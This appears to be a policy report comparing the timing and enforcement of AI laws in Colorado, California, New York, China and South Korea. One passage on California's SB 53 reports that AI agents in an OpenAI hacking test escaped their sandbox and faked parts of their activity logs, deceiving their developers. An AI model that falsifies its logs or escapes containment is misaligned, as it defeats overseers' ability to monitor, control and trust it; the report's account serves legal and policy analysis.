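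One dispute was over who should pay when an AI system discriminates. The language Polis released in March made the developer liable if a customer used the system as designed, and the customer liable if it altered or misused the system, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The final law divides liability between the two according to each one's share of the fault. It holds the developer liable only for intended uses, and it bars either company from shifting the cost of its own discrimination onto the other by contract.

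The long wait before the law took effect made it easier to put off a compromise. Companies had no duties yet and could hope for a better law. Consumer groups could hold out too, because a strong law would apply if the talks failed. The August postponement had the same effect, because the new date fell about seven weeks after the end of the 2026 regular session. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and Polis signed it 13 days later, 47 days before the old duties were due to start.

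The delay between the law's passage and its start date was probably not the only reason it was amended. The governor had openly invited changes, and a law that took effect sooner might also have been amended afterwards. But by then, amending it would have meant taking away rights people were already using, which is usually harder than cancelling rights nobody has had yet.

### Which duties survive

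| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Public statement about high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Documentation for business customers | Developers | Kept in revised form |
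| Notice that a system helps make a decision | Deployers | Kept |
| Chance to correct personal data | Deployers | Kept |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The change in the last row matters for companies that could provide human review but would find it expensive. The 2024 law would have required them to offer it, but the new law may let them refuse.

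The new law also requires deployers to send a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and developers and deployers must keep records for three years. Most health-care decisions by organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law are exempt. The new law drops the 2024 law's general duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but a separate Colorado law on chatbots, which also applies from January, requires a similar disclosure.

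Suppose an employer's software ranks women below equally qualified men. The impact assessment and yearly reviews in the original law could have revealed the pattern before many women were rejected. Under the new law, a rejected woman receives an explanation and can ask for a review, but she cannot see how the software treated other applicants. She can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law if she suspects bias. Colorado has moved much of the work of finding discrimination from companies to the people it harms.

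Colorado's 11-month delay is shorter than the EU's 16-month delay for hiring software. But the EU kept most of its high-risk duties, while Colorado dropped its law's central duty.

### Arguments for and against the change

Technology companies argued that the 2024 law would impose heavy costs and drive firms away from Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that many also feared private lawsuits, even though the law gave individuals no new right to sue. The state never enforced the law, so nobody can test whether companies would have left.

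The replacement bill had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" and said it protected consumers through transparency.

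In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected to both the further delay and the loss of many safety and testing requirements.

A company that needs another year to prepare an impact assessment has a reason to ask for a later deadline, but not for the requirement to be dropped. In the special session, legislators only delayed the law, and they then used the extra time to renegotiate it. A company that expected them to drop the assessments had little reason to start one. The objection that the duty of care was vague was a better reason to rewrite the law, but legislators could have clarified the wording without removing the duty.

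### The federal campaign and the xAI lawsuit

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Taft notes that the order named Colorado's law. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot suspend a state law, so the administration needed a judge or Congress to do that.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. It argued that the 2024 law violated the constitutional right to free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). On 24 April, the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado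 AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department based its objection on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The 2024 law required companies to guard against unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a system that ignores race or sex still produces worse results for one group. The department argued that this forced developers to discriminate in order to even out the results. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

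The court did not rule on either argument. On 27 April, a magistrate judge granted a joint request by xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to suspend enforcement until the court had considered xAI's planned request for an injunction. The state had agreed to this order, although McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes it as blocking the state.

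The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, who introduced the replacement four days after the order. The working group had published the replacement's main terms more than three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not produce them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider concern about overregulation, and cites the federal campaign and the EU's similar postponement. The working group was meeting before Trump signed the December order and the EU reached its deal, but federal opposition to state AI laws began earlier and may have influenced the group.

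The case could still affect enforcement in 2027. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to request an injunction after "final adoption of rulemaking" for the 2024 law or any replacement. If Weiser adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January, almost four weeks after the new duties begin. HR Dive (2026) read the order to mean that passing a replacement law would be enough to start the 28 days. Under either reading, xAI would need new arguments, because the new law drops the duty that xAI challenged.

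Federal officials continued to criticise the old law after Colorado replaced it. In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### The attorney general's unfinished rules

The new law requires Attorney General Weiser to adopt rules on explanations, data correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day companies' duties begin. Even if he meets the deadline, companies may have almost no time to study the final rules.

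Some basic questions were still open in June. The law covers a system only if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) asked the public how to recognise such influence, and what makes human review "meaningful" or "commercially reasonable". The answer to the first question could determine whether the law covers software that ranks job applications for a recruiter who reads them all but starts with the highest ranked.

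Weiser's office filed draft rules on 11 August and planned to circulate a revision by 23 September (the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), but the revision is dated 6 October. At a public hearing on 26 October, business groups complained about the short time left to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*), while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. By early December, there was no public sign that Weiser had adopted final rules.

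The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date they bind companies (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If Weiser agreed to twelve months and published the rules in December 2026, the duties in them would start 22 months after the original date. He may lack the power to grant the delay, because the legislature set the January date in the statute.

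According to Crenshaw, Weiser instead promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and does not define those terms. It may also be short-lived, because voters elected Jena Griswold in November to succeed Weiser (Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*), and she can set her own priorities.

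The law lets the attorney general immediately pursue a company that knowingly breaks it. For other violations that can be corrected, the attorney general must first send a warning and give the company 60 days to fix the problem. This requirement expires in 2030. If an employer rejected an applicant on 1 January 2027, it would have until 31 January to send an explanation. If it missed that deadline by mistake and received a warning the next day, the state could not sue before early April. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

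## California: a frontier model law, an agency rule and a blocked law

California's legislators have passed several narrow AI laws rather than one broad law like Colorado's, and a separate privacy agency writes its own rules. A law on frontier developers took effect three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Rules on automated decisions will start to apply more than six years after voters called for them. A law on election deepfakes took effect immediately, but a federal judge blocked most of it 15 days later.

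| Measure | Adoption | Application date | Delay | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill (SB) 53, on frontier developers | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months | In force |
| Privacy agency's rules on automated decisions | 23 September 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 15 months | Waiting to apply |
| Assembly Bill (AB) 2839, on election deepfakes | 17 September 2024 | 17 September 2024 | None | Void since August 2025 |
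| AB 2013, on training data | September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 15 months | In force during a lawsuit |

### The frontier law and its vetoed predecessor

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced his first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers to take safety precautions before training a very large model, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down a dangerous model. A new state board would have updated the law's scope and set auditing standards. If a model caused death or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

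Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. In his veto message, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it lacked an empirical basis. He then commissioned a report from a group of academics, who published it in June 2025.

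Wiener had introduced a successor, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Newsom signed it on 29 September (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law applied from 1 January 2026, almost 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill, and all but the last 94 days of that time passed before Newsom signed it.

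SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the abandoned federal reporting rule. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All covered developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

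The attorney general has been able to sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation since the day the law took effect, so the total delay was three months.

### Why three months was enough

Few companies develop models above the threshold, and most of them already did much of what the law requires. Legislators wrote in the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks. A company can also meet its duty to report on a new model through the model card or system card (a document on the model's abilities and risks) that it would normally publish anyway.

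The state had little to prepare either. SB 53 does not prescribe what a safety framework must achieve, so no standards body or agency had to define an acceptable level of risk first. The Office of Emergency Services had to open a channel for reports, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

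The bill named no start date, so it followed the state's default, under which most new laws take effect on the following 1 January. Legislators could keep the default because companies had so little to build. They gave developers an extra year under AB 2013, the law on training data, which also doesn't depend on an agency rule but covers far more companies.

According to the committee's analysis, amendments made to satisfy opponents removed SB 53's independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million. They also limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. These changes probably did more to win Newsom's signature than to shorten the delay after it, because a stricter bill would have had the same default start date.

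### Disputes in the first year

The first public accusation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The safeguards were meant to prevent models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The framework required them for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that its wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

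As the case shows, SB 53 is unusual in making a company's own framework legally binding, unlike the commitments in the EU's code of practice. But vague commitments are harder to enforce, and a company can change a commitment it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The Hugging Face attack that OpenAI disclosed in July was a more serious case. It began in an internal hacking test. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

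Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The category has an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to an outside investigation by the research nonprofit METR. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) interprets the exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. That interpretation is open to doubt, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and the models' deception of OpenAI was a side effect. Even if the exception did not apply, a regulator would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater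 risk of catastrophe.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. The veto caused a delay of roughly one year, since SB 1047 would have begun to take effect in January 2025. The delay continues for outside audits, which SB 53 still does not require. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. OpenAI, which also opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

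Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Companies' reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027.

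Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and then issued a subpoena, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports. In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and does not depend on it, so the suit is weak evidence that the new law works. By early December there was no public sign of a penalty under SB 53.

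California is now doing some work after its frontier model law has taken effect that other legislatures do beforehand. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer (the lead writer), Ziosi and colleagues, lists basic choices the state still faces, including how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Several of the report's contributors helped to shape the approach it recommends. In December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill that would go further and slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If legislators pass it in 2027 without an urgency clause, it will normally take effect in January 2028.

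### New York's RAISE Act

New York adopted a similar law more slowly. Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that legislators agreed to amend the Act and she signed it on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act applies from 1 January 2027, just over twelve months after the first signing and nine after the second. New York is using part of the extra time to create an office within its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Illinois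 has also enacted a frontier law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### Six years for rules on automated decisions

On 3 November 2020, Californians voted for Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. The measure required the agency to write rules on businesses' use of automated decision-making. Businesses must comply with those rules from 1 January 2027, 74 months after the vote.

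| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the agency, other privacy rules, early drafting | November 2020 to November 2023 | 37 |
| Work on the draft before a formal proposal | November 2023 to November 2024 | 12 |
| Public comments, revisions and approval | November 2024 to September 2025 | 10 |
| Time for businesses to prepare | September 2025 to January 2027 | 15 |

Half of the time passed before the public saw a draft. The California Privacy Protection Agency did not exist when voters gave it the task. State leaders appointed its first board in March 2021, and the board then had to hire staff. Proposition 24 set a July 2022 deadline for final rules, but the agency worked first on other parts of the privacy law and did not finish the rules for those parts until March 2023.

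Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act* dates the first draft on automated decisions to 27 November 2023. The agency formally proposed the rule a year later, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, dates the proposal to early 2023, when the agency was asking for preliminary comments. Counted from early 2023, the rule took a little over two and a half years to write, which is typical of the federal rules that GAO examined. Much of the difference in time from SB 53 arose because California had to set up the regulator first.

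The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) reports that the agency held several hearings and received hundreds of comments. In response, the agency cut large parts of its draft rules. Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025) reports that it removed references to artificial intelligence and the provisions on behavioural advertising (advertising based on a person's past activity) after feedback that included comments from Newsom. The agency also limited the rules to technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which Hooper Lundy's *California*, a health-law blog, describes as narrower than the earlier proposals.

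An employer might use a program to rank job applicants. If the employer automatically rejects everyone in the bottom half, the program replaces a human decision and the rules apply. If a recruiter reads every application, knows how to interpret the ranking and is free to ignore it, the employer is probably exempt, even if the ranking influences the choice. Colorado's new law might cover the employer in both cases, because its test of material influence is looser.

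The board approved the final text by five votes to none on 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks that regulations are lawful, approved it on 23 September. The rules entered into force on 1 January 2026. They cover businesses that use automated technology for "significant decisions" about consumers (Skadden, 2025). These businesses will have to notify consumers beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The agency can already fine businesses under the privacy law, so it should be able to enforce the new duties as soon as they apply.

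The long process gave opponents more chances to weaken the rules, as in Colorado. But it also produced a text that the board adopted unanimously, and legislators have not reopened it in the period before it applies. Businesses have had the final wording for 15 months, while Colorado companies were still waiting for theirs a month before the deadline.

### A deepfake law blocked after 15 days

A California law can take effect as soon as the governor signs it if two-thirds of each house declare it urgent. Legislators did this for AB 2839, which Newsom signed on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. It restricted deceptive AI-made or digitally altered content about candidates and elections from 120 days before an election until, in some cases, 60 days after it. People who received such content could sue whoever distributed it. The law allowed satire only if it was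 labelled.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos under the name Mr Reagan, sued the day the law was signed. HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by his lawyers, describes the later steps. On 2 October, 34 days before the election, federal judge John Mendez granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped the state from enforcing the law, except for a disclosure rule for audio-only content, while the court decided whether the law was valid. The state did not appeal.

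A judge decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction before hearing the full case. The challenger must normally show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and that an injunction would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Speakers can show irreparable harm more easily because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. An election parody, for example, loses most of its purpose if it cannot appear until after the election.

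The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech, including much false speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. California argued that AB 2839 targeted knowing falsehoods that cause real harm. Mendez found that the law was too broad and that its labelling requirement forced satirists to speak against their will.

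Mendez reached the same result in his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025) on 29 August 2025, almost eleven months after the injunction. He ruled for Kohls and the other challengers, who included the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that he had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, earlier that month. That law would have required social media platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates.

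AB 2839 was the fastest of the California laws to apply, taking effect as soon as it was adopted. But it protected voters for only 15 days and was mostly suspended on election day. The speed may even have increased the risk of the law being blocked, because applying it in the middle of a campaign gave Kohls a strong reason to ask for immediate relief. A later start would have left more time for argument, but it would not have cured the constitutional fault.

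Unlike a postponement by a legislature, an injunction sets no new application date. The duties apply again only if the judge lifts the order, a higher court reverses it or legislators write a law that the court will accept.

### The training-data law in court

AB 2013 has survived its first legal challenge. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a general summary of their training data that covers twelve topics. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law began to apply. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". It based its case partly on free speech and partly on the constitutional rule that government may not take private property without compensation.

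Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction in an order dated 4 March 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), though press reports date the decision to 5 March. He let xAI's lawsuit continue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But he found that xAI's trade-secret argument was too abstract and that the company had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

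The outcomes differed partly because AB 2839 restricted what people could say about an election, which is the kind of speech American courts protect most strongly. AB 2013 makes companies disclose facts about a product, and courts generally give states more freedom to require that. The evidence also mattered, because Kohls could point to particular videos that AB 2839 would affect, while a company defending a trade secret must identify the secret in some detail without giving it away.

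xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records a brief filed in support of transparency on 22 July 2026. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, expects much more litigation. The duty to publish has remained in force throughout. If Bernal had blocked it and the case had then moved at the pace of Kohls's, developers would have waited until about the end of January 2027 for a final ruling, and a further appeal could have followed.

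## Short delays in China and South Korea

China's internet regulator has repeatedly put AI rules into force within six months of publishing the final text, twice within about a month. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a broad law like the EU's, took effect a year after promulgation, on the date legislators had set. Long delays are therefore avoidable. But Chinese companies get little notice and can rarely challenge a rule in court, and the South Korean government suspended most enforcement for at least the first year.

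### Four Chinese rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued each rule below jointly with other government bodies. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, for example by swapping faces. The newest rule covers AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality to offer lasting emotional contact.

| Rule | Draft published | Final text published | In force | Draft to final | Final to force |
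|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 317 days | 30 days |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 93 days | 33 days |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 14 September 2024 | 14 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 181 days | 171 days |
| AI companions | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 104 days | 96 days |

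TAG Alliances (2023), a network of law firms, dates the final generative AI rule to 10 July, the date on the order. The CAC published the order three days later.

All four rules took effect on the date in the final text, and officials could act against violators from the first day, so the total delay equals the scheduled delay of one to six months. Even counting from the public draft, the slowest rule took less than a year to take effect. The generative AI rule applied 258 days after the launch of ChatGPT, less than half the time the EU's AI Act took just to enter into force.

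The public draft is a late starting point, however, because outsiders cannot see how long the CAC works on a text before releasing it.

### How China shortens the process

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not need a new statute for each rule. Its generative AI rule rests on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, according to Digital Policy Alert's translation. The public could comment until 10 May 2023. According to the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the agency adopted the text at an internal meeting 13 days later, on 23 May, and six other government bodies approved it.

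Each rule is also narrow. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the companion rule leaves out customer service, work assistants, education and research. The companion rule adds to the earlier rules instead of replacing them, so a companion app must still register its algorithm, label its output and follow the rules on training data. Officials could therefore concentrate on what was new about companions, such as emotional dependence.

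The drawback is that existing rules may not cover a new kind of product. The lawyer Sarah Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that earlier rules gave only limited guidance on ethics, AI agents and human-like chatbots. Regulators have been filling those gaps one at a time. In March 2026, for example, several agencies issued measures requiring organisations that do ethically risky AI work to set up ethics committees.

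The government also issued a mandatory national standard for the labelling rule, and both applied from the same day. The standard specifies where a visible label must appear and what information a file's metadata must contain, so companies knew how to comply. On the day the rule on AI companions took effect, however, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that officials still had to work out the details of supervision and promote supporting standards, according to 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. China let that rule take effect anyway, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk rules in a similar position.

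A company that objects to a Chinese rule has little chance of stopping it in court. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, someone challenging a particular official decision can ask the court to review some of the lower-level documents behind it, but not formal ministerial rules such as the one on generative AI. A Chinese company could not have obtained an order like the one that suspended California's deepfake law after 15 days.

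### Changes between draft and final text

Short consultations have still changed the rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) found that the CAC toned down several duties in the generative AI rule and added a statement that development and security were of "equal importance". The April draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final text requires them to take effective measures to improve it. The CAC also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

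The draft on AI companions set off a heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The consultation lasted 30 days, from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, by the technology company Tech Jacks Solutions, reports that the final rule covers fewer services than the draft. Unlike an American agency, the CAC does not have to answer comments publicly, so outsiders can't tell whose objections affected the rule.

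### What companies had to do in 96 days

The companion rule requires substantial work from providers. They may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must identify underage users and move them to a restricted mode, give parents controls, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life appears to be in danger. They must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launching a service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a service has completed these steps before listing it.

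Some duties are precise, such as a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but others leave officials wide discretion. The rule forbids providers from catering excessively to users or inducing emotional dependence, but sets no threshold for either. If an app greets a lonely user each morning with "I missed you", its maker cannot be sure whether this is allowed until an official decides. The CAC can also require a new safety assessment in any circumstances it chooses.

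The fines are small. Unless another law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop registering users or to close the service would cost most companies far more.

### Enforcement in China

The regulator's main tool is a requirement that providers register generative AI services that could influence public opinion. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been registered, and another 955 applications built on registered models had gone through a simpler local procedure, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total included 133 services added in September and October, of which only one was a companion service.

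Filing gives officials leverage over a company without the need for a fine. The numbers are evidence that the process operates on a large scale, but they don't measure whether companies obey the rules afterwards.

The CAC also runs campaigns against particular abuses. In June 2025, it reported that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. These self-reported totals combine violations of AI rules with older content offences, so they are weak evidence of how well any single AI rule works. By early December 2026, there was no public record of a fine under the companion rule, which had been in force for less than five months.

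### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea also had a short delay, but it used a single broad statute. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it applied from 22 January 2026. The Act covers high-impact AI (systems that may seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example in lending, hiring or medicine), the labelling of AI-generated content, and the safety of the most capable models. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials presented the rules for the most capable models as a world first. They were at most the first by a single country, because the EU's duties for advanced models had applied since August 2025.

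The International Trade Administration (2025), a US government agency, had expected the detailed rules in the first half of 2025, but the Ministry of Science and ICT did not open the formal consultation on its enforcement decree until 12 November. Comments closed on 22 December (Ministry of Science and ICT, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Two days later, the ministry said it would keep the decree largely as drafted and rejected calls to suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Companies then had 29 days before the law applied.

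The ministry kept the date by giving up most enforcement at the start. It promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it would generally carry out no investigations and impose no fines. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for exceptional cases. In months from promulgation, the delay is:

total delay = 12 (scheduled) + 0 (slippage) + at least 12 (enforcement gap) = at least 24 months

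The AI Act itself sets the EU's one-year gap for general-purpose models, but South Korea's gap is a ministry policy, so officials can extend or end it without a vote in parliament. South Korea's fines are low, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the threat of an investigation may have mattered more than the fines to large companies.

A critical analysis published by IAPP argues that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The comparison is fair for fines but goes too far for the duties, because a company that fails to label a deepfake is already breaking the law. The duties also prompted companies to seek advice, and the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법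 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

### Unclear duties after the start date

The law also left many questions open. Of the 461 enquiries, 212 were about transparency and 117 about whether a system counts as high-impact. The ministry's guidelines let a company mark AI-generated content invisibly if it also tells users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made it. Companies complain that this removes most of the benefit of an invisible mark, and the statute itself does not distinguish between visible and invisible marks.

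It is also unclear who has to comply. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), gives the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The Act applies to businesses that provide AI, and the bank could argue that it provides only loans. If that reading is right, the bank need not tell applicants that AI assessed them, and they may never know there is something to challenge. By contrast, the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, worries that the law regulates companies' internal AI as strictly as services for customers. This was partly why it asked for 19 changes in October, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박, 2026).

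The government is revising its guideline on high-impact AI and aims to publish it in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period could end on 22 January 2027, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the ministry had extended it. If the period ends then and the guideline is not published until the end of June, companies will face fines for about five months under criteria that the government is still revising.

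Members of parliament also introduced nine bills to amend the law between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage dangerous models, and another would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. An earlier set of amendments, mainly to promote AI in the public sector, took effect on 21 July.

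### Speed against consultation

The case for enforcing rules quickly is strongest when harm is already spreading. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese schoolchildren found that over 60% had used AI and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them, according to the People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026). With a three-year delay, many of them would have left school before a rule took effect. Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 郭 that the companion rule would also push companies to compete to make healthy products instead of addictive ones. Such endorsements deserve some caution, because Chinese state media seldom publish criticism of a new rule.

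The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang is more sceptical of the system as a whole. In *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its technology companies, she argues that concentrated power lets officials act fast but makes policy swing between laxity and sudden crackdowns. If so, a company that complies with the published rule may still be unable to predict how officials will treat it next year. A longer consultation would not prevent such swings, though it might expose a badly drafted duty before it binds anyone.

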